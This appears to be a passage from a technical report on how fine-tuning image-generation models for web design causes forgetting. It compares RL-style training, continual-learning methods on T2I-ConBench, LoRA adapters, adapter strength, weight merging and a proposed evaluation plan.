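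These methods are based on the assumption that smaller or fewer weight changes mean less forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested this on a small network that classified pictures of digits and clothes. They found that large weight changes sometimes caused no forgetting, while small ones sometimes caused a lot. They also measured how well various quantities predicted forgetting, using R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for a useless one. R² was 0.34 for the total change in the weights, 0.58 for the change weighted by Fisher information, and 0.96 for the change in the network's outputs on the new task.

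### Training on the model's own samples

That last result is part of an argument about why some kinds of training cause less forgetting than others. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples from elsewhere, while online reinforcement learning (RL), which includes reward training like Flow-GRPO, trains it on its own outputs. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that RL causes less forgetting because it tends to find the ways of doing the new task well that are closest to what the model already does. They call this principle RL's Razor.

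Suppose a base model, prompted for a sign that reads "Open", draws a correctly spelled red sign 30 percent of the time, a correctly spelled blue one 10 percent and a misspelled one 60 percent. Ideal reinforcement learning with a spelling reward removes the misspelled signs and leaves the ratio of red to blue unchanged, so 75 percent are red and 25 percent blue. Supervised training on pictures of blue signs also fixes the spelling but makes every sign blue. The KL divergence of the trained model from the base model is ln 2.5, or 0.92, after reinforcement learning and ln 10, or 2.30, after supervised training.

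Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under some simplifying assumptions and with a reward of either 0 or 1, a basic form of RL ends at the model closest to the starting model among those that always earn the reward. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) uses a simple theory of classification to give a related explanation. In this theory, supervised training can cause forgetting even when every example is correct, because it also fits the examples' style, like the blue of the signs.

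In their main experiments, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions or using software tools, and a robot controller on picking up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared RL with supervised training at equal performance on the new task. The RL models performed almost as well as before on unrelated tests. The supervised models lost substantial older abilities as they improved on the new task, most sharply in mathematics. The RL runs had no explicit KL penalty.

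Two further experiments suggest that staying close to the base model reduces forgetting, whether the training is supervised or RL. In the digit task, the network could name any even digit when shown an even one and any odd digit when shown an odd one, so many sets of answers were correct. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the correct set closest to the base model's existing answers. Supervised training on that set caused less forgetting than RL. On science questions, they repeatedly collected the language model's own correct answers and trained it on only those, which preserved old abilities about as well as full RL.

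*Retaining by Doing* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for several families of language model. It attributes RL's advantage mainly to training on the model's own samples, and suggests that generating new samples at the start of each pass through the data may be enough.

A firm could apply this idea by having its model draw many web pages, training it on the good ones, and repeating the process. But this can only strengthen abilities the model already shows at least occasionally. If the model never draws a readable paragraph of small text, there will be no good paragraphs to train on.

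### Does RL's Razor hold for image models?

Nobody appears to have shown this for image models in a similar comparison, at equal performance on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues say the link between KL divergence and forgetting is untested in more diverse kinds of generation.

Training a model on its own samples doesn't always prevent damage. In the Flow-GRPO experiments, which trained this way, a spelling reward without a KL penalty lowered the quality of pictures for general prompts. Guo and colleagues saw damaged colours and textures after both supervised and reward training. One possible reason is that many image rewards have no natural end point. A model can always raise its beauty score a little by moving further from the base model, whereas the spelling on a sign is either correct or not.

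Reward methods also differ in how far they move the model from its pretrained state. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) tracked this distance as KL divergence in Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1-dev and a FLUX.2 model. Its method usually kept the model closer to the original than the alternatives did, though in one setting the model drifted further. The paper takes low divergence to mean less forgetting, but that link still needs testing in image models. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) compared reward methods on the 4-billion-parameter FLUX.2-klein. Two established methods scored slightly higher on some measures of quality, but the new method kept much more of the variety among pictures for the same prompt.

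*On-Policy Self-Distillation in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained on a single reward also got higher scores from three other scoring models. But those models judge pictures in general, so the result doesn't show whether the trained versions could still draw a rare animal.

Training on the model's own samples can also put unwanted text in pictures, a side effect of particular interest to design firms. In *StepX-OPD*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined several abilities, including drawing text, in one model by having specialist models correct it on its own unfinished pictures. They found that combining abilities this way makes models write words from the prompt into pictures that should contain no text. Asked for a fishing boat at dawn, a design model with this fault might write "DAWN" across the sky. They offer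 a variant of the method that makes this less common.

The closest test of domain training is by Jiang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *D-OPSD*. They wanted to train distilled models on ordinary captioned pictures without a reward. Their method runs the model in two roles. The student sees only the caption, c. The teacher sees the caption and the training picture together, c⁺, which is possible because the text encoder belongs to a family of language models that can also take images. The student draws a picture in K steps, and at each step training moves its estimate towards the teacher's:

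L(θ) = E [(1/K) Σₖ ‖u(xₖ, tₖ, c; θ) − u(xₖ, tₖ, c⁺; θ̄)‖²]

Here xₖ is the student's own unfinished picture at step k, and θ̄ is a slowly updated average of the student's weights.

Jiang and colleagues trained all the weights of each denoising network on 25,000 anime pictures. FID here measures success in the domain, and a lower score is better. Higher scores are better on the two general tests.

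| Model and training | FID, anime | GenEval | DPG-Bench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Z-Image-Turbo, before | 48.7 | 0.754 | 84.8 |
| Z-Image-Turbo, ordinary fine-tuning | 82.2 | 0.159 | 70.0 |
| Z-Image-Turbo, D-OPSD | 40.5 | 0.717 | 84.1 |
| FLUX.2-klein, before | 45.2 | 0.816 | 85.6 |
| FLUX.2-klein, ordinary fine-tuning | 98.8 | 0.111 | 56.2 |
| FLUX.2-klein, D-OPSD | 38.3 | 0.730 | 83.9 |

D-OPSD preserved far more of the models' general abilities than ordinary fine-tuning did. But ordinary fine-tuning also broke the models' ability to draw in a few steps, which made even the anime pictures blurry. It left a distilled model with a GenEval score of 0.159, whereas the undistilled Z-Image scored 0.658 after Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned it in the ordinary way. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from starting with a distilled model, and D-OPSD's remaining advantage is much smaller.

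D-OPSD may also have preserved more of the model's general abilities because it learned less of the anime style. Its distance from the training pictures was 0.109, compared with 0.084 for the undistilled model, where lower means a closer match. A fair test of RL's Razor would compare models that had learned the style equally well. D-OPSD also took 1,918 hours of processor time, compared with 1,066 for ordinary fine-tuning. It fails if the teacher can't produce something like the training picture even after seeing it, which might happen with web pages full of small text.

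### T2I-ConBench

In *T2I-ConBench*, Huang and colleagues compared ten training methods on the same models and pictures. They mainly used PixArt-α, a mid-sized transformer, and repeated part of the work on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

The benchmark has two domains built from things that the base model drew badly. The nature domain has 2,513 pictures of gerenuks (a kind of antelope), Spix's macaws, quokkas, pomelos and squid, including 1,043 of gerenuks but only 25 of squid. The body domain has 4,177 pictures, of which 2,356 show poses such as crossed arms and 1,821 show people with common animals. A FLUX model generated about 80,000 pictures for the two domains, and people removed the poor ones, leaving fewer than a tenth. The benchmark also has four items with only a few real photographs of each: two particular dogs, a cat and a sneaker.

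Huang and colleagues trained models on four items and two domains, nature and body. They used three kinds of sequence: the items one after another, nature and then body, or a mixture of items and domains, which they ran in both orders. Each domain had 3,000 training steps with 256 pictures per step, and each item had 500 steps with four pictures per step.

The ten methods include plain sequential training of all the weights, an L2 penalty, EWC, HFT and MoFO. Replay kept 10 percent of the pictures from each finished task. The other four methods use LoRA at rank 16:

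- SeqLoRA trains the same add-on on every task.
- IncLoRA trains a new add-on for each task and adds them all to the base weights, W₀ + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ and so on.
- O-LoRA does the same, but adds the penalty λΣⱼ‖BⱼᵀBᵢ‖², which pushes the new add-on to use different directions from the earlier ones.
- C-LoRA penalises the new add-on for changing the same entries in a weight matrix that earlier add-ons changed.

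Joint training on all the tasks at once served as a reference.

Huang and colleagues measured four things. To test general ability, they used FID against real photographs of everyday scenes and a score for combining objects, attributes and relations correctly. To test the new tasks, they used a model of human preferences for the domains, and a vision-language model that judged whether a picture showed the particular dog, cat or sneaker. For forgetting of earlier tasks, they calculated

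forgetting = (score just after learning − score at the end) / score just after learning

and averaged it over all tasks except the last. If a dog scores 0.40 after its own training and 0.10 at the end, forgetting is 0.75. A negative value means that later training helped. The fourth measurement was whether a model could combine things from different tasks in one picture, such as a child feeding a quokka.

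### Two domains, then four items

The domain sequence is the closest to web design. These are the results for PixArt-α after it was trained on the nature domain and then the body domain. Lower is better for FID and forgetting, and higher is better for the rest.

| Method | FID | Combining objects | Body | Nature | Both domains in one picture | Forgetting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Base model | 26.3 | 0.338 | 0.297 | 0.273 | 0.264 | – |
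| Joint | 29.0 | 0.333 | 0.303 | 0.285 | 0.458 | – |
| Plain sequential | 30.0 | 0.338 | 0.294 | 0.274 | 0.388 | 0.039 |
| Replay | 29.7 | 0.351 | 0.301 | 0.289 | 0.418 | −0.007 |
| L2 penalty | 27.1 | 0.343 | 0.299 | 0.286 | 0.398 | 0.000 |
| HFT | 28.9 | 0.344 | 0.301 | 0.284 | 0.388 | 0.010 |
| MoFO | 29.8 | 0.342 | 0.299 | 0.280 | 0.428 | 0.020 |
| IncLoRA | 28.3 | 0.352 | 0.301 | 0.287 | 0.408 | 0.001 |
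| C-LoRA | 26.2 | 0.341 | 0.292 | 0.288 | 0.393 | −0.003 |

Replay protected the nature domain best, but its FID was almost as bad as that of plain training. This is as one would expect, because while the model learned body poses, the replay buffer held about 250 nature pictures and no general photographs of subjects such as kitchens or buses.

C-LoRA kept the FID at the base model's level, but partly by preventing the model from learning the second domain. The body score ended slightly below where it had started. The L2 penalty looks like a better compromise. It limited the rise in FID to 0.8, compared with 3.7 for plain training, and still improved the model on both domains. EWC did little better than plain training, with an FID of 29.8 and forgetting of 0.037.

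The item sequence gave a very different ranking.

| Method | FID | Likeness to the items | Two items in one picture | Forgetting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Base model | 26.3 | 0.008 | 0.225 | – |
| Joint | 22.9 | 0.223 | 0.369 | – |
| Plain sequential | 19.8 | 0.233 | 0.322 | 0.872 |
| Replay | 20.8 | 0.270 | 0.369 | 0.143 |
| L2 penalty | 20.6 | 0.158 | 0.328 | 0.796 |
| MoFO | 19.3 | 0.285 | 0.331 | 0.730 |
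| SeqLoRA | 22.0 | 0.053 | 0.350 | 0.661 |
| IncLoRA | 22.0 | 0.185 | 0.328 | – |

Replay was by far the best at preventing forgetting, and the model trained with MoFO drew the items most faithfully. The LoRA methods typically failed to learn new items after the first, so Huang and colleagues could not calculate forgetting for three of the four LoRA methods. They suggest that a small add-on can't represent items that differ so much.

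SeqLoRA scored only 0.053 on single items but 0.350 on pairs. Huang and colleagues conclude that it had learned the items but drew them only for certain prompts. A simpler explanation is that a model can score on pairs without drawing the specific items. A dog of the same breed and similar appearance counts as correct, and some questions are only about the scene, which is how the base model scored 0.225 without having seen the items.

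Huang and colleagues used a weak form of prior preservation with every method in this sequence, including plain training. They added 500 pictures of ordinary dogs, cats and sneakers generated by the base model, with a λ of 0.02. The item results therefore show what each method adds to weak prior preservation, not how it compares with unprotected training.

### Why no method won everywhere

The mixed sequences show how much the order of the tasks matters. Body is again the preference score for that domain.

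| Method | Items first: FID | Items first: likeness to items | Items first: body | Domains first: FID | Domains first: likeness to items | Domains first: body |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain sequential | 28.9 | 0.023 | 0.301 | 19.6 | 0.233 | 0.295 |
| Replay | 30.5 | 0.245 | 0.301 | 29.1 | 0.000 | 0.301 |
| L2 penalty | 27.1 | 0.013 | 0.300 | 20.7 | 0.215 | 0.303 |
| MoFO | 28.8 | 0.035 | 0.302 | 20.5 | 0.395 | 0.295 |
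| C-LoRA | 26.5 | 0.118 | 0.291 | 24.0 | 0.025 | 0.288 |

When the items were taught first, the model retained them with replay but lost them with most other methods. With replay, though, the model failed to learn the items at all if the domains were taught first. By then the replay buffer held nearly 670 domain pictures, while each new item had only a handful of photographs. Huang and colleagues suspect that the old pictures overwhelmed the new ones. A developer could probably prevent this by fixing the share of old pictures in each batch instead of letting it depend on the size of the buffer.

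C-LoRA failed in the same direction, but because its penalty protects whatever the model learned first. It kept some of the items when they came first and hardly learned them when they came last. MoFO has no term that protects earlier tasks, and it did very well on items learned last and very badly on items learned first.

A firm that trains a model on posters and then on web pages may want to use replay to preserve the model's skill at posters. A firm that cares mainly about general picture quality may prefer the L2 penalty, and one that wants to teach the model a single product may prefer MoFO.

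The results also depended on the base model. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, with the domains trained first, plain training raised FID from 9.9 to 19.1. C-LoRA raised it to only 14.1 but gained less than half as much as plain training on the body domain. HFT raised it to 16.7 and gained almost as much as plain training. Replay, which had failed to learn the items on PixArt-α, learned them as well as plain training did.

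### Why joint training was not an upper limit

In *T2I-ConBench*, other methods often beat joint training, which researchers often treat as the best possible result because the model sees all the tasks throughout and can't forget one. Joint training reached a likeness of 0.223 with only the four items to learn, but only 0.073 with the domains included, because the 6,690 domain pictures far outnumbered the few photographs of the items. Balancing the batches might have fixed much of this, so the result is evidence against joint training on badly unbalanced data more than against joint training itself.

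Joint training also did not give an upper limit on general ability, because it covered only the new tasks. Its data included no more pictures of kitchens or buses than the data for plain training, and its FID on the domains rose from 26.3 to 29.0. Estimating how much a model can learn without losing general ability would require training it on the domains and a large general dataset together.

Huang and colleagues also list 48,000 steps for joint training on the two domains, eight times the 6,000 for the sequential methods. The extra steps may account for some of the differences between joint and sequential training.

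### How far the benchmark applies to web design

A firm that downloads a model and trains it once, on web pages, has no earlier task. Under the rules of *T2I-ConBench*, its replay buffer would be empty and EWC would have no importance values, so both methods would be the same as plain training in that first round. The benchmark therefore doesn't test how well they would work with general pictures, which is how a web design firm would want to use them. The L2 penalty and sparse updates work from the first round, so their results carry over more directly.

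FLUX generated the domain pictures, so some of the rise in FID may come from the model adopting FLUX's visual style rather than losing the ability to draw some subjects. Training on real screenshots would instead push the model towards flat colour and small text.

The two scores also test general ability only narrowly. The combination score barely moved for most methods, and FID can miss the loss of a few concepts. Huang and colleagues didn't check which unrelated subjects the models could still draw, or measure changes in colour or in variety between seeds.

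Some of the smaller differences may not be reliable, because the result tables give no margins of error and a few entries look like copying mistakes. When training started with the items, HFT and MoFO have the same FID to four decimal places and nearly identical scores elsewhere. When it started with the domains, the combination scores of all four LoRA methods exactly match those from the separate domain sequence, even though the models had since trained on four more items. The large differences, such as replay's effect on forgotten items, are safer to rely on.

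The ranking of methods can also depend on how much of the network a developer trains. *Same Methods, Different Rankings* (Iordache, Burceanu and Dascalu, 2026) compared methods on five sets of small images and found that their order often changed with the number of trainable layers. Those were classification tasks, but the result is still a good reason not to choose a method for Qwen-Image by its rank on PixArt-α.

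Drift correction, which penalises changes in the model's outputs, worked well for single subjects, but none of the ten methods uses it, and nobody seems to have tested it on thousands of screenshots. The most promising way to keep general abilities is probably to have the base model draw pictures for a wide range of prompts and penalise changes in the fine-tuned model's estimates on those pictures. A firm would have to choose λ by training with several values and comparing what each version had learned and lost.

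## Does a removable adapter solve the problem?

A firm can train a LoRA on web pages and store it in its own file as an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a program can load and unload. The base weights W stay the same, because the program adds the trained product BA only while the adapter is active. Unloading the adapter therefore restores the base model's general abilities. For example, the model will draw the same fishing boat it drew before the training if the prompt, seed and settings are the same.

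Removing the adapter restores the base model, but a firm that used full fine-tuning could also go back to the base model if it kept a copy. The adapter mainly reduces how much data the firm has to store and load to switch between the two versions. Z-Image's denoising network takes up about 12.3 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, while a LoRA with 1 percent as many weights takes up about 0.12 gigabytes.

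Unloading the adapter restores the base model, but it also removes the web design training. A bakery's home page with a portrait of the baker needs both the adapter's layouts and the base model's skill with faces and hands. The adapter has to stay active while the model draws the portrait, so the quality of the face depends on how much the adapter damages that skill while it is active.

### Why an adapter changes unrelated pictures

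An active adapter should arguably do little damage. For an input x, the LoRA changes a layer's output by BAx, which is zero whenever Ax is zero. In a layer with 3,000 inputs, a rank-16 LoRA responds to only 16 independent input directions, and Ax is zero along the other 2,984. *LoRAtorio* (2025) concludes that an adapter has a negligible effect on inputs unlike those it was trained on.

For a random input, only about 0.5 percent of the squared length would lie in those 16 directions. But the inputs inside an image model aren't random. The network probably uses many of the same internal features for a face on a web page and a face in a painting, and training makes A respond to features that are common in the training pictures. A network also has many layers, so a small change in an early layer alters the input to every later one.

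### Evidence from language models

Most of the detailed research on LoRA and forgetting concerns language models. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman, Portes and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on programming and mathematics, using either full fine-tuning or a LoRA of rank 16, 64 or 256. They measured forgetting with three tests of common sense and school science.

After training on 20 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of Python code, the fully trained model averaged 54.5 percent on the general tests, compared with 61.7 percent for the rank-256 LoRA. But the fully trained model was also better at programming, solving 26.3 percent of a set of problems at the first attempt, compared with 22.4 percent for the LoRA.

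It is fairer to compare models that have learned equally well. When Biderman and colleagues trained on programming questions with answers, the rank-256 LoRA matched full fine-tuning on the programming problems and forgot less. In mathematics, full fine-tuning gave the better trade-off. The rank-256 LoRA forgot nearly as much, scoring 56.7 percent on the general tests after 16 passes through the data, compared with 55.9 percent for full fine-tuning. LoRAs with higher ranks generally learned more and forgot more.

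The learning rate can change the result. Biderman and colleagues used the rate at which each method learned best. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) found that full fine-tuning at a lower rate, with the same optimiser as in pretraining, could learn more and forget less than LoRA.

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, looked for the cause of LoRA's forgetting in the weights. A weight matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each with its own strength. Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to the existing strong patterns, but LoRA often added strong new patterns unlike any of the old ones. They call these new patterns intruder dimensions. In one language model trained on mathematics, they cut the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30 percent of its strength. Forgetting fell by a third and accuracy in mathematics by only 0.1 percent, so about a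 third of the forgetting was unnecessary for the new skill.

They also trained a small language model on six tasks in turn, merging each LoRA into the weights before starting the next. The LoRA models lost their earlier abilities faster than the fully fine-tuned one. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) found the opposite with another small model, BERT, where average forgetting was 0.6 percent with LoRA and 19.9 percent with full fine-tuning. But LoRA's final average accuracy was lower, at 59.5 percent compared with 64.5 percent. Because the evidence is mixed, a firm that trains on posters and then on web pages would do better to keep two separate adapters than to merge the first before training the second.

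### Tests on image models

The closest equivalent for image models is Li, Lu and Liu's *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026). They taught FLUX.2-klein-base-4B, a recent open-weights transformer, to draw 28 objects, training a separate adapter on three photographs of each. They gave the base and adapted models the same seeds and four prompts unrelated to those objects, including the Eiffel Tower at night and an astronaut on a horse.

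Drift here is 100 × (1 − cosine)/2, where the cosine compares the DINOv2 features of the two pictures. It is 0 when the pictures are identical and 50 when their features have nothing in common. The table compares LoRA with orthogonal fine-tuning (OFT), which multiplies the base weights by a trained rotation instead of adding to them. Each row pairs adapters of roughly equal size. Higher likeness means a better match to the object in the photographs.

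| LoRA rank | Likeness, LoRA | Drift, LoRA | Likeness, OFT | Drift, OFT |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 73.0 | 12.1 | 73.4 | 17.3 |
| 8 | 73.9 | 11.4 | 73.6 | 19.2 |
| 16 | 71.9 | 10.7 | 73.4 | 43.6 |
| 32 | 72.8 | 16.1 | 74.1 | 44.9 |

The firm could unload any of these adapters, and all of them learned the objects about equally well. While active, however, the largest OFT adapters changed the unrelated pictures almost completely. LoRA changed them much less, but it always changed them somewhat. Rank alone doesn't explain the differences, since the learning rate for rank 32 was more than three times that for rank 16. Some of the changes may be harmless, such as a horse facing the other way.

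The ordinary training loss would have been a poor measure of this drift. On 200 general captioned photographs, OFT had a lower loss than LoRA in three of the four pairs, even though OFT's pictures had changed more in all four.

Li, Lu and Liu also tried to undo the damage by restoring the strongest patterns in each weight matrix to their original form. For a rank-32 LoRA trained on a cat, this reduced drift by 6.7 points, from about 15, but also reduced likeness to the cat by 12.4 points. Weakening the intruders in Shuttleworth and colleagues' language model had sacrificed almost none of what it had learned. The two repairs aren't identical, but the results suggest that the damage in an image model may not be as easy to separate from what the adapter has learned.

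That study did not include full fine-tuning. In earlier experiments on single subjects, full fine-tuning did about twice as much damage as LoRA to a model's ability to recognise objects. *Open Vision Banana* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on Qwen-Image-2.1. The model was trained to analyse photographs by painting the answers, for example by colouring the object that a phrase describes white and everything else black. The starting checkpoint scored 0.498 on this task, based on how well the white area overlapped the object. After 10,000 more steps on a mixture of tasks, the score was 0.489 with LoRA and 0.241 with full fine-tuning.

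Full fine-tuning had therefore halved performance on a task that was still in the training mixture. At judging distances, it did better than LoRA on one test set, about equally well on another and worse on a third. The comparison supports LoRA as the safer choice for this model, but Lin and colleagues ran each method only once and didn't measure whether either version could still generate ordinary pictures.

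### Trainable layers on a frozen model

Besides using LoRA, a developer can train a model without changing its base weights by inserting new layers between the old ones and training only those. Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *FrozenDrive* that this can also damage a model. They wanted Stable Diffusion 1.5 to draw street scenes from several car cameras at once, with the views matching one another and the previous frame.

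One version added trainable attention layers to make the camera views match. The views did match, but the model responded poorly to the prompt "Snowy weather. Heavy snow", which described weather missing from the training data. The proposed method, FrozenDrive, instead feeds the features of all the cameras and of the previous frame into the image model's original attention layers, adding no new weights to that model. A separate trained network supplies the road layout. FrozenDrive placed the lane markings as accurately as the version with extra layers and still drew convincing snow.

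For the snow prompt, Jeong and colleagues compare FrozenDrive with the extra-layers version only through example pictures. Their CLIP scores, which measure how well pictures fit the weather description, compare FrozenDrive with two other systems. They also describe the extra-layers version inconsistently, once as extra layers on a frozen model and once as involving partial fine-tuning, so changes to the original weights may have caused some of the damage.

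| Pictures | Rain | Night | Snow |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Real photographs, normal weather | 0.230 | 0.232 | 0.195 |
| Real photographs, requested conditions | 0.256 | 0.266 | 0.271 |
| DriveArena | 0.257 | 0.272 | 0.228 |
| MagicDrive-V2 | 0.262 | 0.271 | 0.218 |
| FrozenDrive | 0.260 | 0.275 | 0.251 |

All three systems did well on rain and night, which were in the training data. On snow, FrozenDrive closed 73 percent of the gap between the scores for normal weather and real snow, compared with 43 percent for DriveArena and 30 percent for MagicDrive-V2. But MagicDrive-V2 is built on a video transformer, and the systems differ in other ways, so we can't tell from the scores how much of FrozenDrive's lead comes from freezing the model.

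Snow corresponds to any subject missing from a design firm's screenshots. Testing only under the training conditions would not have shown the difference between these systems.

### Adapter strength

Most programs let the user set an adapter's strength, s:

W′ = W + sBA

The strength of a LoRA adapter can be scaled by a factor s, where s = 0 gives the base model and s = 1 applies the full adapter. Pixelship recommends half strength for its web design LoRA to preserve more of the base model's abilities. Whether this works depends on how the adapter's effect grows with s, and that growth is rarely linear.

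Suppose one part of the network controls how much empty space a picture leaves for a headline. It calculates a score, a, and converts it to a share between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ). For a web page prompt, the base model's score is −2 and the adapter adds 6. For a fishing boat prompt, the base score is −5 and the adapter adds 4.

| Strength | Web page, score | Web page, share | Boat, score | Boat, share |
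|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | −2 | 12% | −5 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 73% | −3 | 5% |
| 1 | 4 | 98% | −1 | 27% |

Half strength adds exactly half as much to each score. But the web page gets 71 percent of the full effect and the boat only about 16 percent, so the firm keeps most of the benefit and avoids most of the damage. This result depends on the numbers. If the web page had also started at −5, half strength would have raised its share to only 12 percent, compared with 73 percent at full strength. A real model has many such nonlinear steps and repeats them at every drawing step.

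Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2024) analysed a simplified transformer in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*. They found signs that the model forgets little until the update passes a threshold size, then forgets much more. If image models behave this way, slightly reducing the adapter's strength could help a lot near the threshold but hardly at all elsewhere.

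In an extreme example from video models, *DART* (2026) reused LoRAs on models distilled to need only a few steps and measured how much of each adapter's effect carried over. The score was 0.07 at a strength of 0.25, almost zero at 0.5, 0.12 at 0.75 and −0.46 at full strength, which is well below the score without any adapter. A firm that trains its LoRA on the undistilled Z-Image and loads it on the Turbo version should therefore test several strengths on Turbo.

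Guidance further complicates the choice of adapter strength. DiffSynth-Studio, a program for training and running image models, has an option for *Z-Image* that applies a LoRA only to the estimate made with the prompt, and not to the one made without it. At a guidance scale of 4, this option multiplies the adapter's shift by four, so half strength with the option on could change the picture more than full strength with the adapter applied to both estimates.

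### Interpolating and merging weights

A fully fine-tuned model also has a kind of strength setting, because a developer can mix its weights with those of the base model:

W_λ = (1 − λ)W + λW_trained

This equals W + λ(W_trained − W), so with a LoRA it is the same as setting the strength to λ. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that such mixtures can work because models trained from the same base tend to stay in one region of low loss, so the loss also stays low on the straight line between them.

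Mixing two checkpoints doesn't change all abilities equally. Lin and colleagues averaged an earlier and a later checkpoint in equal parts. The later one was better at judging distances in rooms but worse at labelling street scenes. The average had only 15 percent of the improvement and 27 percent of the loss. None of six mixtures matched or beat the earlier checkpoint on every test.

Merging an adapter means adding its update, sBA, to the original weights, W, and saving the result. The merged model runs as fast as the base model and needs no special software, but in practice the firm can no longer remove the adapter unless it keeps the original weights. Subtracting sBA later may not restore them exactly, because computers round the merged weights when storing them.

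A developer can also merge several adapters into one model. For two, the average is

W′ = W + ½B₁A₁ + ½B₂A₂

To combine two adapters by averaging, the developer has to average the products B₁A₁ and B₂A₂. Each adapter then works at half strength, and the effect of that is uncertain. Averaging the B and A matrices separately and then multiplying them gives ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁), which leaves each adapter at a quarter of its strength and adds two terms that pair matrices never trained together.

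Merging seems to work best when the adapters have similar aims. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained LoRAs with different reward settings, all meant to improve images in general, and averaged their updates. FLUX.2-dev gained 69 points on a public leaderboard, though the gain came from the whole recipe, not from averaging alone.

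Models trained for conflicting tasks are harder to combine. *OptIMerge* (Shah, Pokle and colleagues, 2026) merged models that repair photographs, such as one for motion blur and one for poor focus. Simply averaging the models produced visible flaws. The paper's method uses 100 to 500 pictures to learn how to mix the models in each layer, and the merged model did almost as well as a single model trained on both tasks. Posters and web pages may have more in common than these two repairs do, but a house style with black backgrounds and one with white could conflict just as badly.

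### One model, several adapters or separate specialists

Suppose a firm wants Z-Image to produce ten kinds of design. The sizes below cover only the denoising network and assume that each LoRA is 1 percent of the network's size.

| Arrangement | Storage | Main risks |
|---|---:|---|
| One merged model | 12.3 GB | Domains interfere, and the damage affects every picture |
| Base model and ten LoRAs | 13.5 GB | The program loads the wrong adapter, or the right one damages the photographs on a page |
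| Ten fully trained specialists | 123 GB | Each may lose general abilities, and switching between them is slow |

Training a separate model for each domain prevents the domains from damaging one another. Character.ai, for example, has a separate manga model, which protects its other pictures from the manga training. Separate models don't protect a portrait on a web page, because the web page model still has to draw it. Each model also has to be tested and updated separately, and the same is true of separate adapters.

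Keeping adapters separate only helps if the program picks the right one for each request. In a design tool the choice can be simple, because the user may already have clicked on "web page" or "poster". If the user only types a prompt, the program must choose based on the wording, and "a modern kitchen with clean lines" might wrongly activate the web page adapter. *AutoLoRA* (2025) automates the choice by finding suitable adapters for each prompt and learning how strongly to apply them.

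Choosing one adapter for the whole picture still leaves the baker's portrait unprotected. Among the alternatives to merging, *Training-Free Multi-Concept LoRA Composition with Prompt-Aware Weighting* (2026) describes methods that apply different adapters to different areas of a picture. A design program could adapt this idea by using the base model's estimate inside the box for the portrait and the adapted model's estimate everywhere else:

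estimate = m · u_base + (1 − m) · u_adapted

Here m is 1 inside the box and 0 outside it. Each step needs both estimates, which roughly doubles the computation, and the program needs the portrait's position before it starts. The base model's lighting and colours may also clash with the rest of the page. There appears to be no published test of this on web pages.

An option that takes less compute is to draw the whole page with the adapter, cut out the portrait, add some noise to it and let the base model redraw it. With little noise, the portrait keeps the pose and colours that suit the page, but it may also keep a badly drawn hand. With more noise, the base model can correct the hand, but the baker may no longer look towards the headline.

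## How should a model post-trained on web design be tested?

No standard test appears to compare a base model with its web design version on both web pages and other tasks. The plan below assembles one from published benchmarks and ordinary statistics. Nobody has validated this combination, so its sample sizes and limits are only suggestions.

The firm should run the trained model and the exact checkpoint it started from with the same prompts, seeds and resolution. It also has to use a prompt expander with both models or with neither, because rewriting prompts can change the results a lot. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) found that rewriting raised the share of Qwen-Image's pictures that matched every part of the prompt from 26.8 to 35.8 percent.

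### Four groups of prompts

The plan uses four groups of prompts, because a failure means something different in each.

| Prompts | Examples | What a failure probably means |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | A bakery's home page with a headline and three products | The training hasn't taught web design well enough |
| Web pages with demanding pictures | A restaurant's home page with a photograph of squirrel fish; a team page with six different faces | The model can lay out a page but can't draw what belongs on it |
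| Ordinary prompts unrelated to design | A fishing boat at dawn; three red apples and one green pear | General abilities have suffered |
| Ordinary prompts that share words with design captions | A window with rain running down the glass; a menu on a café table; a coat with a missing button | Words have taken on their web design meanings |

The firm should test the model with web page prompts written both as plain requests and in the format of its training captions. If only the plain requests give poor pages, the model has come to depend on the caption format.

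Each picture that is hard to draw should be tested both as part of a web page and in a prompt of its own. For example, if the base model draws a heron well and the trained model fails both on the page and alone, training has damaged its ability to draw herons. If the trained model fails only on the page, it more likely has trouble with small pictures or with combining a picture and a layout.

The last two groups are most useful when compared. If success falls by 4 points on unrelated prompts and by 12 on prompts with shared words, the words themselves probably account for about 8 points of the second fall, provided the two groups were equally difficult. Pairing similar prompts, such as "a button on a wool coat" and "a zip on a wool coat", helps keep the difficulty equal. The firm can find suitable words by listing the most frequent ones in its captions and picking those that also have an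 everyday meaning, such as "card", "banner" and "cookie".

After post-training on web design, a model can draw the right object but make the picture look like a web page. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) tested for unrequested styles by having a vision-language model answer four yes-or-no questions about each test picture. A design firm could ask about flat backgrounds, empty space for a headline, unrequested text and browser frames, then compare how often the answer is yes before and after training. Diversity and safety corrections need separate tests.

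### Benchmarks for composition and prompt-following

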